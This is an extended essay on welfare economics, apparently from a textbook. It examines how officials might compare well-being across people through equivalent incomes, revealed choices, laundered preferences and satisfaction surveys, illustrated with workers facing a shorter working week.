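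Fleurbaey and Adler also disagree about whether attitudes to risk belong in a measure of well-being. Two people might live identical lives and rank possible lives in the same order, but one might be more cautious about gambles. Their equivalent incomes would be the same, but the lottery method implies that they can't be equally well off in every situation they might share. Fleurbaey objects that neither life contains any uncertainty once it has been lived. Adler replies that people constantly have to ask which risky choice is best for them, and that a full theory of well-being should be able to answer. His reply shows that risk attitudes matter when choosing on someone's behalf, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that the cautious person is living a better or worse life.

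The evidence is mixed on how much the choice between equivalent income and the lottery method matters in practice. Adler and Decancq report a comparison by Decancq and Dirk Neumann, based on about 20,000 people in Germany, in which the two methods identified largely the same people as worst off. The methods' results were closer to each other than to those based on income, an objective index or subjective well-being. But Schokkaert and Decancq's study of Russia between 1995 and 2005 found some substantial differences between the two methods.

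### Asking people to compare lives

Perhaps citizens could make the comparisons themselves. Harsanyi suggested that people have "extended preferences", which rank whole lives, including the preferences of the person living them, as well as their own possible situations. Rosa could ask whether she would rather be Miriam, with Miriam's faith and a free Friday afternoon, or Tom, with Tom's ambitions and a full week at the bench. If she can answer, she has compared two people with different standards. Greaves and Lederman think such preferences make sense. We readily say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, though he will never have the choice.

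Harsanyi also believed that everyone would ultimately have the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman reject this, at least if being rational and well-informed doesn't already include having the right values. Rosa may rank pleasant lives highly even when she imagines living them with someone else's values, and Tom may do the same for lives of achievement. Officials would then need a rule for combining their rankings. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman show that this leads to a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual rankings into a social one. They recommend giving up one of Arrow's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, the combined ranking of two lives could then depend on how people rank other lives.

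Greaves and Lederman argue that, even with such a rule, any theory built on extended preferences must do one of three unattractive things: override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a vast number of lives incomparable, or explain well-being by preferences in a way that has no firm starting point. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, goes further and argues that preferences alone can't support any comparisons between people. Since some comparisons are plainly true, he concludes that not all information about well-being comes from preferences.

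Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, substantially revises Harsanyi's account. In the version he later presents with Decancq, an "ethical deliberator" ranks possible lives and chooses the scaling factors. She must follow Tom's preferences when she compares two lives he might lead, and Rosa's when she compares two lives Rosa might lead. When she compares Tom's life with Rosa's, she has to use her own judgement, and two conscientious deliberators could disagree about whether the shorter week affects Tom or Rosa more.

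## Learning people's standards from their choices

Every method for comparing citizens starts from each person's own ranking of possible lives. Economists usually infer these rankings from people's choices. If someone chooses one option when she could have had another, they say she has revealed a preference for the one she chose. Suppose the workshop adopts the 36-hour week and then offers voluntary shifts on Friday afternoons. A worker who turns down a shift at £25 and accepts one at £35 has revealed that she values the free afternoon at between £25 and £35. If all her choices are consistent, an economist can combine them into a single ranking.

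Choices only reveal preferences among options that people face. In an example from Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, 56 per cent of a population choose cars over buses and 52 per cent choose taxis over the metro. These choices don't show whether most people prefer cars and taxis together to buses and the metro together, because those who prefer both cars and taxis could make up anything from 8 to 52 per cent of the population. If every share in that range is equally likely, the chance that they are a majority is 2/44, which matches Baujard's figure of 4.55 per cent. The chance that a majority prefers the combination is a little higher, since someone who much prefers cars to buses might want cars and taxis together despite slightly preferring the metro to taxis. Similarly, if Miriam has never had the option of a free Friday afternoon shared with her whole congregation,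 none of her choices shows what she would give up for it.

### From preferences to well-being

According to Dalton and Ghosal, standard welfare economics assumes that the preferences people reveal represent their best interests. Baujard summarises six reasons Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson gave to doubt this. People act on false beliefs, and they care about things other than their own well-being. Their preferences change, and they sometimes want things they wish they didn't want. Some people have expensive or antisocial tastes, and others choose under coercion or manipulation. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012), in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice*, mention a foreigner in London who forgets to look right before crossing the road and is killed by a car, though his choice to cross does not reveal that he preferred to die.

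Hausman's three conditions for treating choices as evidence of well-being exclude many of these cases. The person must have true beliefs about her options, be a competent judge of her own good and choose for her own sake.

In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch illustrates the conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. If a woman knows that the drink would kill her, can judge that dying would be bad for her and is choosing for her own sake, she will not drink it. If she does drink it, at least one condition has failed. She may not know what arsenic is, she may be in an emotional crisis, or she may be trying to prove to the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned.

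If one of Hausman's platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off, already settles what is good for people, officials do not need to study their choices. Hersch therefore suggests a more charitable reading, in which officials extrapolate. If officials can use platitudes to confirm that people choose well in familiar cases, they may trust people's choices in similar cases that no platitude covers, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

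But platitudes can support using surveys as well as choices as evidence, and extrapolating doesn't remove that problem. Surveys sometimes fail in odd ways. In one experiment, people reported being happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copy machine. But Hausman's conditions have exceptions too, and he asks only that they hold well enough.

This matters because the measures sometimes disagree, as they did in a study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman that Hersch discusses. The patients' preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but a fairly strong one (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Suppose one procedure lasts ten minutes, with pain of 8 out of 10 throughout, and another adds five further minutes at 3. The longer procedure includes all the pain of the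 shorter one plus more, but the average of its worst and final pain is 5.5 instead of 8, so patients would tend to prefer it. An official who goes by preferences would recommend the longer procedure, and one who adds up pain moment by moment would recommend the shorter.

Hausman could reply that these patients misremember how much the procedure hurt, so their preferences rest on false beliefs. This reply works for most of them, but not for a patient who has studied the full record of her pain and still prefers the gentler ending. She meets all three conditions, and the record is accurate. Hersch concludes that officials in this position must either commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds, or stop trying to promote well-being. He accepts that using preferences may be easier and may show more respect for autonomy, but denies that this makes them a better measure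 of how well people's lives go. But his objection counts equally against surveys, so it gives officials no reason to abandon choices for something else.

### One choice, three explanations

Hausman's second condition, that people are competent judges, is harder to drop than it looks. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even an observer who could predict what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out what that person wants.

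They treat behaviour as the product of two things that nobody can see. One is a reward function, *R*, which gives each action in each situation a number for how well it serves the person's goals. The other is a planner, *p*, which is the method, sensible or not, by which the person turns those goals into actions. The person's whole pattern of behaviour, π, is what the planner produces from the goals:

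$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem is that for any pattern of behaviour and any goals, some planner turns those goals into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the goals are.

A single choice of Tom's is enough to see what this means. At one o'clock on Friday he can stay at his bench or go home, and he stays. Here are three explanations:

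| | Value of staying | Value of going home | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted Tom | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
| Perverse Tom | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Aimless Tom | 0 | 0 | Stays, whatever the values are |

All three Toms stay at the bench, but closing the workshop on Friday afternoons would harm devoted Tom, benefit perverse Tom and make no difference to aimless Tom. Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because anything he does next is consistent with his serving his goals, frustrating them or having none. Asking him wouldn't help either, because answering is also an action, and perverse Tom might give the answer that serves him worst.

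Preferring the simplest explanation of Tom's choices doesn't rule out perverse Tom. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach using a standard mathematical measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. A program for perverse Tom is a program for devoted Tom with two minus signs added, one in front of the goals and one in front of the planner, so it is almost as short. Aimless Tom is simple too, since his program only has to list what he does.

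A realistic account of Tom is probably longer than any of these, because it has to include how and when he makes mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and biases would need a huge number of facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, given a reasonable programming language. They argue informally, though persuasively, that the realistic account is more complex.

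What restores an answer is an assumption about the person's goals or planner that doesn't come from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". A common one is that people are noisily rational, which means that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. In its usual form, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

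$$P(\text{stay}) = \frac{e^{v(\text{stay})}}{e^{v(\text{stay})} + e^{v(\text{go})}}$$

If Tom stays on nine Fridays out of ten, the formula implies that staying is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to him than going home. The formula rules out a perverse Tom, who would choose the better option less often, but it also treats every regular mistake as a preference. If Tom stays because he always forgets how tired he will be by evening, the formula still gives 2.2. Correcting for this requires a further assumption, either about the mistake (for instance, that people underestimate future tiredness by a certain amount) or about goals (for instance, that nobody values exhaustion for its own sake).

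Hausman's conditions are assumptions of this kind, so the theorem doesn't refute him, but it does show that he could never establish them from behaviour alone. His third condition requires more than knowing people's goals. Even if officials knew that Tom's goal was to stay at the bench, they wouldn't know whether he was staying for his own sake or for an apprentice's.

A defender of the preference view can reply that we all make such assumptions about one another every day, and that we mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and hope that a small set of shared assumptions will be enough. Assuming that people usually choose fairly well by their own standards doesn't seem unfair to Rosa, Tom or Miriam. Cases are harder when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically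 different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Rosa may think that someone who turns down any amount of money to keep Friday afternoon free isn't weighing things up properly, but Miriam would say that she has weighed them up properly. An official inferring Miriam's values from that choice has to decide which of them is right.

### When choices conflict

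People's choices also contradict each other. Suppose Rosa turns down Friday overtime when her manager asks on Monday, but accepts it when he asks on Friday morning. She may see her interests clearly on Monday and give in to temptation on Friday, or she may appreciate only on Friday how much the money would mean to her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that choices alone can't settle which interpretation is right, and they propose a method that leaves that question open.

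They separate the options a person is choosing between from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day, the order of a list or which option is the default. Their rule is that *x* is better for her than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the conditions and whatever else is on offer. In symbols,

$$x \, P^* \, y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

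where *X* is the set of options, *d* is the conditions and *C* is what she chooses. The rule leaves overtime and the free afternoon unranked for Rosa, since she has chosen each of them over the other. But if she always turns down overtime at £10, the free afternoon is better for her than a £10 shift.

The method never ranks options in a circle, even for people who choose in circles. Suppose someone picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* when offered two at a time. When offered all three, she has to pick one, and any pick breaks the circle. If she picks *a*, she has chosen it with *c* available, so the method does not rank *c* above *a*. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a person's choice.

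The rule also can't override the pedestrian's choice in London unless officials first exclude that choice from the evidence. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but would like objective criteria for them. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert think that judgments about which choices are suspect will always be partly subjective. Clear cases of misinformation are easy to judge, but someone still has to decide whether to count Rosa's choice on Monday or her choice on Friday.

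Bernheim and Rangel are not trying to recover a hidden goal, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not undermine their approach. Bernheim describes it as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, instead of well-being or underlying objectives. This is perhaps the cleanest reply available to a defender of preferences, but a government that follows the method can say only that it respects Rosa's choices, not that they are good for her in any further sense. Its reason for following her choices would have to be that they are hers to make.

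The method would also be of little use if people were so inconsistent that it left almost everything unranked. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, checked this with two sets of data. In the first, 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. They faced every possible combination of the plans, and 53 per cent chose inconsistently. For those students, the method still ranked 80 per cent of the pairs of plans on average, though for 9 per cent of them it ranked half of the pairs or fewer.

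The second set of data covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. All of them were inconsistent at some point, but the method ranked 99.2 per cent of the pairs of baskets they had bought. For 19 per cent of the shoppers, the rankings contained circles. The method is guaranteed to avoid these only when the data include choices from every combination of options, which grocery data don't. According to an earlier version of *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the method gives no clear guidance for most of the patterns of choice that people could in theory display. Since it ranked nearly all the pairs here, real people are evidently inconsistent in limited ways.

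These figures are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the method works. Once someone has chosen each of two options over the other, no further evidence can restore the ranking, so some pairs may look settled only because the shopper had few chances to change her mind. Groceries are also a much easier case than working hours, because people buy groceries every week, but few choose between working 40 and 36 hours a week more than once or twice.

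Even an incomplete ranking can guide policy. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert explain how the method replaces a single figure for compensation with a range. Suppose Tom never gives up his Friday hours for less than £15, always gives them up for more than £25, and wavers in between. The law clearly leaves him no worse off if it comes with £30 a week for him, and clearly leaves him worse off if it comes with £10. Officials face a hard decision only if the sum falls inside the range. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert extend the idea to comparisons between people, giving equivalent income an upper and a lower bound too. They argue that using bounds is sensible even for someone who thinks people have complete and "authentic" preferences about a good life, because officials never know those preferences exactly.

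### Choosing the less happy option

Even if Rosa's choices were consistent and well informed, they might not be the ones that would make her happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allows six. Most people said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with their lives. Others answered only one of these questions, so that the researchers could check whether answering one affected the other.

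On average, the two answers matched 83 per cent of the time. When they didn't, the mismatches mostly went in one direction. In Denver, 12 per cent of people expected to be happier with more sleep but said they would take the higher-paying job, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. The Cornell students showed larger gaps on some of the choices that resembled important decisions in their own lives. These percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness:

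| Choice (A or B) | Answers match | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Family Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| More sleep or more income | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Selective college or sociable college | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62 | 35 | 3 |

The students chose against their own predictions of happiness, so bad forecasting can't explain these gaps. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because the main findings held up when Benjamin and colleagues corrected for random errors, using data from some 230 students who took the survey twice. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but people also gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

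For a hedonist, choices are decent evidence with a known bias. People chose money more often than they expected it to make them happier. An official who values a free afternoon by what workers would give up for it may therefore get a lower figure than one who looks at its effect on their happiness. Tom would deny that this is a bias. He expects to enjoy his free Fridays but would still choose the bench, much like a student who chooses a practical career over a more enjoyable one.

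The results also make Hausman's third condition harder to apply. A student who gives up some happiness for her family's sake is at least partly choosing for other people. But if she gives it up for a sense of purpose, officials can't tell whether she is promoting or sacrificing her own well-being without deciding whether purpose is part of well-being, which they had hoped to avoid.

The obvious weakness of the study is that participants' answers had no consequences for them. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, the same team, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, later surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training posts. The trade-offs between features of a post, such as its prestige, that were implied by the students' choices again differed substantially from those implied by their expected well-being.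 As in the earlier study, answers about life satisfaction came closer to the choices than answers about feelings did. This extends the finding to a high-stakes decision, but it is not an independent replication.

### Corrected and adapted preferences

Many defenders of the preference view accept that actual choices are a poor guide and, like Adler and Decancq, would launder people's preferences first. Richard Arneson developed a thorough version of this approach in a set of essays from 1990. On his account, a person's welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences she would have for herself after ideally extended deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. This excludes the pedestrian's fatal step and anything people want only for others. As Voorhoeve explains in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Arneson also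 considers the account neutral, because the state names no goods of its own. The good is "an empty basket" that each person's considered evaluations fill.

Officials can't watch Tom deliberate ideally, so they would have to infer his preferences by correcting his behaviour for mistakes. But two accounts of his mistakes can fit that behaviour equally well. Tom may work late because he loves the craft, or he may be copying the other craftsmen when he would rather be at home. Laundering gives him a strong preference for the long week on the first account and a preference for the short one on the second. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert point out that it is often impossible to identify the correct model from choices.

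Deprivation makes it still harder to say what counts as a mistake. Amartya Sen described a contented beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, all of whom might judge that their lives were going well. They may have adapted to their circumstances by wanting less. But people can be content with their situation and still prefer a better one. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert observe that a population's reported satisfaction can stay level while people judge that their situation has greatly improved, because their standards have risen along with it. Similarly, a labourer who says he is satisfied may still take better wages if offered them. A defender of preferences can therefore argue that adaptation is a bigger problem for satisfaction surveys than for choices.

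The argument doesn't help with someone who turns down the better option when it becomes available. Suppose a woman refuses a well-paid job because she believes that a wife should stay at home. Officials can't tell from her refusal whether she has adapted to having no alternative or would hold the belief under any circumstances. They could look at how she formed the belief, and discount it if it came from coercion or from an environment that was too limited. But they would need to say how limited is too limited, and by some standards Miriam's religious upbringing would count.

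### When the standard itself changes

Some changes of preference don't involve any mistake or deprivation. Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to art school and remain a struggling artist, or go to business school, lose his love of art and become a successful banker with a banker's ambitions. Paul cares about which values he has as well as about getting what he wants, so he wouldn't want to become someone who sees no point in art, however successful.

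Voorhoeve scores each life from 0 to 1 by the gambles Paul would accept. Life as a struggling artist scores 0.8 by Paul's present values, and life as a contented banker scores 0.3. But if he became a banker, he would score that same banking life 1.

A preference theorist can compare these lives in two ways. If she judges each life by the values Paul would have while living it, the artist's life scores 0.8 and the banker's 1, so business school is good for him. This ignores his wish to remain someone who cares about art. If she judges both lives by his present values, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so business school is bad for him. But by those values, the contented banker would be better off if someone turned him back into an artist, even though he no longer holds them. Averaging his values over time doesn't solve the problem either. If he had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for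 ten, the average could imply that art appreciation classes would be good for him, although he now sees no value in them.

Laundering can't help here, because Voorhoeve stipulates that all these preferences are already fully informed and rational, and that nobody has coerced or manipulated Paul. Not every change in taste causes this problem. A hedonist who used to like fish and now prefers steak can still judge both dinners by the pleasure they give her, whereas Paul's standard itself has changed. Voorhoeve takes the problem as a reason to consider a list of widely valued goods instead.

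A defender of preferences has a partial answer. The scores of 0.8 and 1 come from two different scales, one belonging to Paul the artist and one to Paul the banker, so comparing them is as hard as comparing Rosa with Tom. The defender could refuse to say which life is better and leave the choice to Paul, who has to decide with the values he has now. The state would keep both schools open and take no view.

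That seems right for a choice of career, which is Paul's to make. But a law on working hours changes many people's values without their consent. After ten years of free Fridays, Tom may have lost interest in the craft and be glad of it. The law would then be good for him by his later standard but bad for him by his current one, and the government has to decide while he still holds the current one.

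## Learning people's standards from surveys

Officials who can't tell from Tom's behaviour what he cares about could ask him. Some governments already run large surveys about well-being. In April 2011 Britain's Office for National Statistics added four questions to a household survey that reaches 200,000 adults a year (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, 2012). People rate how satisfied they are with their lives, how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and how worthwhile they find the things they do.

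These questions ask people how well they are doing. A government that wants to judge Tom's life by his own standard also needs to know what that standard is. If he rates his life satisfaction at 7 out of 10, officials learn something about how he is doing, but not that he cares about his craft or how much of it he would give up for a free afternoon.

### What a score of 7 leaves out

Suppose Rosa and Tom each judge their lives by how much they enjoy themselves and how well their craft is going, and could score both out of 10. Rosa gives enjoyment a weight of 0.8 and craft a weight of 0.2. Her enjoyment is 8 and her craft is 3, so her satisfaction is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. Tom's weights and scores are the other way round, so he also answers 7. Suppose the shorter week then adds a point of enjoyment and takes away a point of craft for each of them. Rosa's satisfaction rises to 7.6 and Tom's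 falls to 6.4. Officials could not have predicted this from the two original answers.

People also judge their lives against what they expect or hope for. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What Good is Happiness?*, describe a person's satisfaction as

$$\sigma_i = \sigma(f_i, R_i, A_i)$$

where *f* is the life the person actually has, *R* is their ranking of possible lives and *A* is their frame of reference, which includes their own past and the people they compare themselves with. The answer they give an interviewer can differ again from σ, because of a passing mood, the interviewer's good looks or a feeling that one ought to sound cheerful. Officials see only this last number. The standard they are looking for is *R*.

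Fleurbaey and colleagues imagine an average graduate in Iceland, with a life expectancy of 81.5 years and an income of $36,510, and an average person with no schooling in Sierra Leone, with a life expectancy of 41.8 years and an income of $806. Both have adapted to their circumstances and report the same satisfaction, but both may still strongly prefer the Icelandic life. Their satisfaction scores don't reflect this shared judgement about living conditions.

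### Estimating weights from satisfaction scores

Thousands of satisfaction scores might show how much weight people give to different parts of their lives, although a single score can't. If people's satisfaction tends to rise by 0.1 points when their street becomes quieter, and by 0.02 points for each extra £1,000 of annual income, a quieter street seems to be worth about £5,000 a year to them. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, reports that researchers have used such ratios to put a price on air quality, airport noise, the risk of terrorism and the death of a relative.

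Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2016), in *Well-being Inequality and Preference Heterogeneity*, used a more careful version of this method to estimate preferences in Russia. They drew on nine rounds of a survey between 1995 and 2005, which gave them 53,873 observations. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life on a five-point scale. In simplified form, the equation is

$$\text{satisfaction}_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \sum_j \beta_{jg}\, x_{jit} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

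Here *x* is how much person *i* has of good *j* in year *t*, and β is the weight of that good for people in *i*'s group, *g*. The five goods are household spending, health, housing quality, having a job and being paid on time, which many Russians were not in the late 1990s. α captures anything permanent about a person, such as a sunny temperament or habitually high standards, and γ captures anything that shifted everyone's answers in a particular year. The weights are therefore estimated from how a person's satisfaction changes when their circumstances change. The ratio of two weights gives a trade-off, such as how much spending a person would give up for better health, and officials can use these trade-offs to calculate equivalent incomes.

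The data clearly showed that the weights differed between people. For example, housing mattered more in rural areas, and young women gave relatively little weight to health. When Decancq and colleagues replaced each group's weights with the average, measured inequality in equivalent incomes fell substantially. In an earlier study of Russian data, Decancq and colleagues found that the groups worst off by equivalent income differed from those worst off by spending or satisfaction scores.

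Some of the trade-offs are hard to believe. The published estimates imply, roughly, that for a man aged 33 or over who lives in a town and has higher education, being unemployed is as bad as a 93 per cent cut in his household's spending, even before counting his lost pay. For a woman under 33 in the same town without higher education, it is as bad as a cut of about 4 per cent. Unemployment may well hurt the man more, but few people would give up nine-tenths of what they live on to avoid it.

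Such figures are a reason to examine Decancq and colleagues' assumption that, other things being equal, people report more satisfaction with one life than another exactly when they prefer it. People's aspirations may rise with their incomes. A pay rise they badly wanted would then do little for their satisfaction, so the estimated weight on spending would be too low and every other good would look too valuable in terms of money. The terms α and γ don't correct for this, because α removes only what is permanent about a person and γ removes only changes that everyone shares.

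The method also finds the standards of groups, not individuals. Decancq and colleagues allowed the weights to vary with whether a person was rural, under 33, male or highly educated, which gives 16 possible groups. If Rosa and Miriam are of similar age and education and live in the same town, the equation assigns them identical preferences. Adding more groups would leave fewer people in each and make the weights less precise. Decancq and colleagues had already dropped the group differences that weren't statistically clear, because keeping them made the equivalent incomes too imprecise.

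Before estimating anything, researchers also have to decide which facts about people count as goods and which merely affect how they answer. In their 2008 paper, Fleurbaey and colleagues treat health, housing and work as goods, and marriage and religion as influences on answers. They acknowledge that someone could consider harmonious relationships crucial to a good life, and say that "ultimately this boils down to an ethical question". If researchers treat Miriam's religious life as only an influence on her answers, then losing it would lower her reported satisfaction but not her measured well-being. Researchers trying to discover her standard would then have excluded most of it before seeing any data.

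Adler concludes that satisfaction surveys are poor evidence of how far people's preferences are met, partly because people differ in both what they prefer and how they use the scale. He thinks officials should ask people about their preferences directly.

### Choosing between described lives

Benjamin and colleagues tried this in December 2011, in a study that the *American Economic Review* published in 2014. They first compiled a list of 136 aspects of life by searching works of philosophy, psychology and economics for everything anyone had seriously proposed as part of well-being, and adding some ideas of their own. They divided religion into 15 aspects that many non-religious people also value, such as having people around you who share your beliefs.

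They then asked Americans to choose between pairs of options. In a typical question, one option rated "somewhat higher" on your health over the next four years and the other "somewhat higher" on your sense of purpose, with everything else the same. Respondents said which they preferred, and whether they preferred it slightly, somewhat or much. A computer chose at random which two, three, four or six aspects would differ and by how much, so the researchers could work out how strongly each aspect affected people's choices. The main results come from 4,608 people and exclude anyone who rushed through the survey in under eight minutes.

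Each person answered eleven questions about personal decisions and five in which they imagined that they and everyone else in the country were voting on a policy affecting the whole nation. The table shows the aspects with the largest weights in personal choices, and life satisfaction, which came eleventh. A weight of 0.46 means that moving an aspect from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other shifted people's answers by 46 per cent of the full range.

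| Aspect | Personal choice | Policy vote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Happiness of your family | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Your health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Quality of your family relationships | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Your financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Your mental health and emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.25 |
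| Your sense of security about life and the future | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Your sense that your life is meaningful | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The policy votes used wording that covered everyone, such as "people's health". Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which appeared only in these votes, had the largest weight, at 0.39. In personal choices, two measures of how happy people feel ranked 31st and 39th, and not feeling anxious, the subject of one of the four British questions, ranked 92nd.

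This method has a clear advantage over the satisfaction equation. Tom only has to say which of two lives he would rather have. He doesn't have to rate his life with a number, so it doesn't matter whether he is a harsh or generous marker, or whether his aspirations have risen. Officials can also ask people about things that rarely change or that they have never had, such as, for Miriam, an afternoon when her whole congregation is free.

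But the published weights come from pooling everyone's answers, not from Tom's alone. Each person answered eleven personal questions, far too few to estimate their own weights for the 113 aspects those questions covered. Benjamin and colleagues say that governments should avoid pooling everyone, and should group together only people who make similar trade-offs. The weights in personal choices were highly correlated between men and women, rich and poor, and so on, at between 0.86 and 0.91. Even so, a sense of purpose ranked 9th among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among the rest, while having people around you who share your values ranked 10th and 60th. An official who used the pooled weights would give Miriam too little of both.

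The words "slightly", "somewhat" and "much" are also imprecise. Benjamin and colleagues can say that people care more about "much" better health than about "much" higher social status, but not how many years of life or how large a promotion people had in mind. For an ideal survey, they suggest measuring each aspect of well-being in its own units where possible, and describing small changes from the respondent's present life. They also warn that weights estimated this way are reliable only for small changes. If officials know how Tom trades free time against craft at 40 hours a week, they still know little about how he would trade them at 20.

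People may also describe themselves as better than they are. Power over others, social status, a higher income than other people and fame after death all ranked at the bottom, with weights close to zero or negative, though much other research suggests that people care a good deal about status. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have, which they don't necessarily see as a fault. Respondents would then be doing some of the laundering that Adler and Decancq allow, instead of the government. This seems fairer to respondents, but it makes their answers a worse guide to how they actually trade off status against other things.

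### Comparing expected happiness with real rankings

If people's satisfaction corresponded to their preferences, weights estimated from satisfaction would match those estimated from choices. The survey of medical students by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues allows a direct comparison. The students' rankings of hospitals are unusually good evidence of what they wanted, because a national matching system would use the rankings to assign them to posts that would shape years of their lives. The system also gives applicants little reason to misstate their preferences.

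The researchers asked each student how happy and how satisfied they expected to be at each of their preferred hospitals, and how the posts compared in features such as prestige. They could then estimate the weight of each feature twice, once from the students' rankings and once from the same students' expected well-being. Suppose the rankings imply that students would give up two points of social life for one point of prestige, while expected happiness implies that they would give up only one. An official relying on happiness would then give prestige, relative to social life, half the weight implied by the students' rankings.

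The real trade-offs differed too. Life satisfaction and a question that asks people to place their lives on a ladder from the worst possible to the best both came closer to the rankings than expected happiness did. Adding up expected happiness over the student's future didn't eliminate the difference. An index of several well-being questions did no better than the life satisfaction or ladder question alone.

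In one respect this was an easy test for the satisfaction method, because the students reported their expected well-being at the time they chose. The Russian data record how people felt after their circumstances had changed, when surprises and shifting aspirations can widen the gap between satisfaction and preference. As in the 2012 study, though, part of the mismatch may come from students choosing for other people's sake.

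### What the numbers stand for

Satisfaction surveys can also mislead officials who use them to compare how well groups are doing. Suppose everyone in group A answers 5, while half of group B answer 3 and half answer 8. B's average is 5.5, so B seems to be doing better. But the people who answer 3 may be much worse off than a 3 on the true scale. If they are actually at 0, and the other answers are accurate, B's average falls to 4 and A is doing better.

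This can happen even if everyone uses the scale exactly the same way, as Bond and Lang stressed in a 2015 presentation of their work. Survey answers only put people in order. Anyone who answers 8 is more satisfied than anyone who answers 5, but we can't tell from the answers how much more. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Bond and Lang set out the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions, and conclude that real data are unlikely ever to meet them.

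For example, a common question offers the answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Each answer covers a range of happiness, and the top and bottom ranges have no known limit. Suppose women give happier answers than men overall. A single man who answers "very happy" could in principle be happy enough to raise the men's average above the women's, and a single woman who answers "not too happy" could be miserable enough to lower the women's average below the men's. Researchers could rule this out only if no man gave the top answer and no woman gave the bottom one.

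Economists usually get round this by assuming that true happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking only if the two curves are equally spread out. Suppose group 1 has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and group 2 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Group 1 looks happier. Now replace every person's happiness *x* with *e* to the power *x*, which keeps everybody in the same order. The average of the new numbers in a group with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* is

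$$e^{\,m + s^2/2}$$

which comes to 2.01 for group 1 and 2.05 for group 2, so group 2 is now ahead. The survey answers fit both versions equally well.

In a companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known results, including the claims that happiness is U-shaped over a lifetime and that growth in national income doesn't make countries happier. They could not obtain any of the nine without an added assumption about how happiness is distributed.

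Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that the field is in trouble if researchers can so easily reverse its results. How easily they can do so depends on how strangely people would have to be using the scale. In the example with groups A and B, A comes out ahead only if the two steps from 3 to 5 add more happiness in total than the three steps from 5 to 8. Each lower step must then be worth, on average, more than one and a half times as much as each higher one. That is possible but far from obvious. If half of B had answered 4 and half 9, the step from 4 to 5 would have to be worth more than the four steps from 5 to 9 put together for A to come out ahead, which is much harder to believe.

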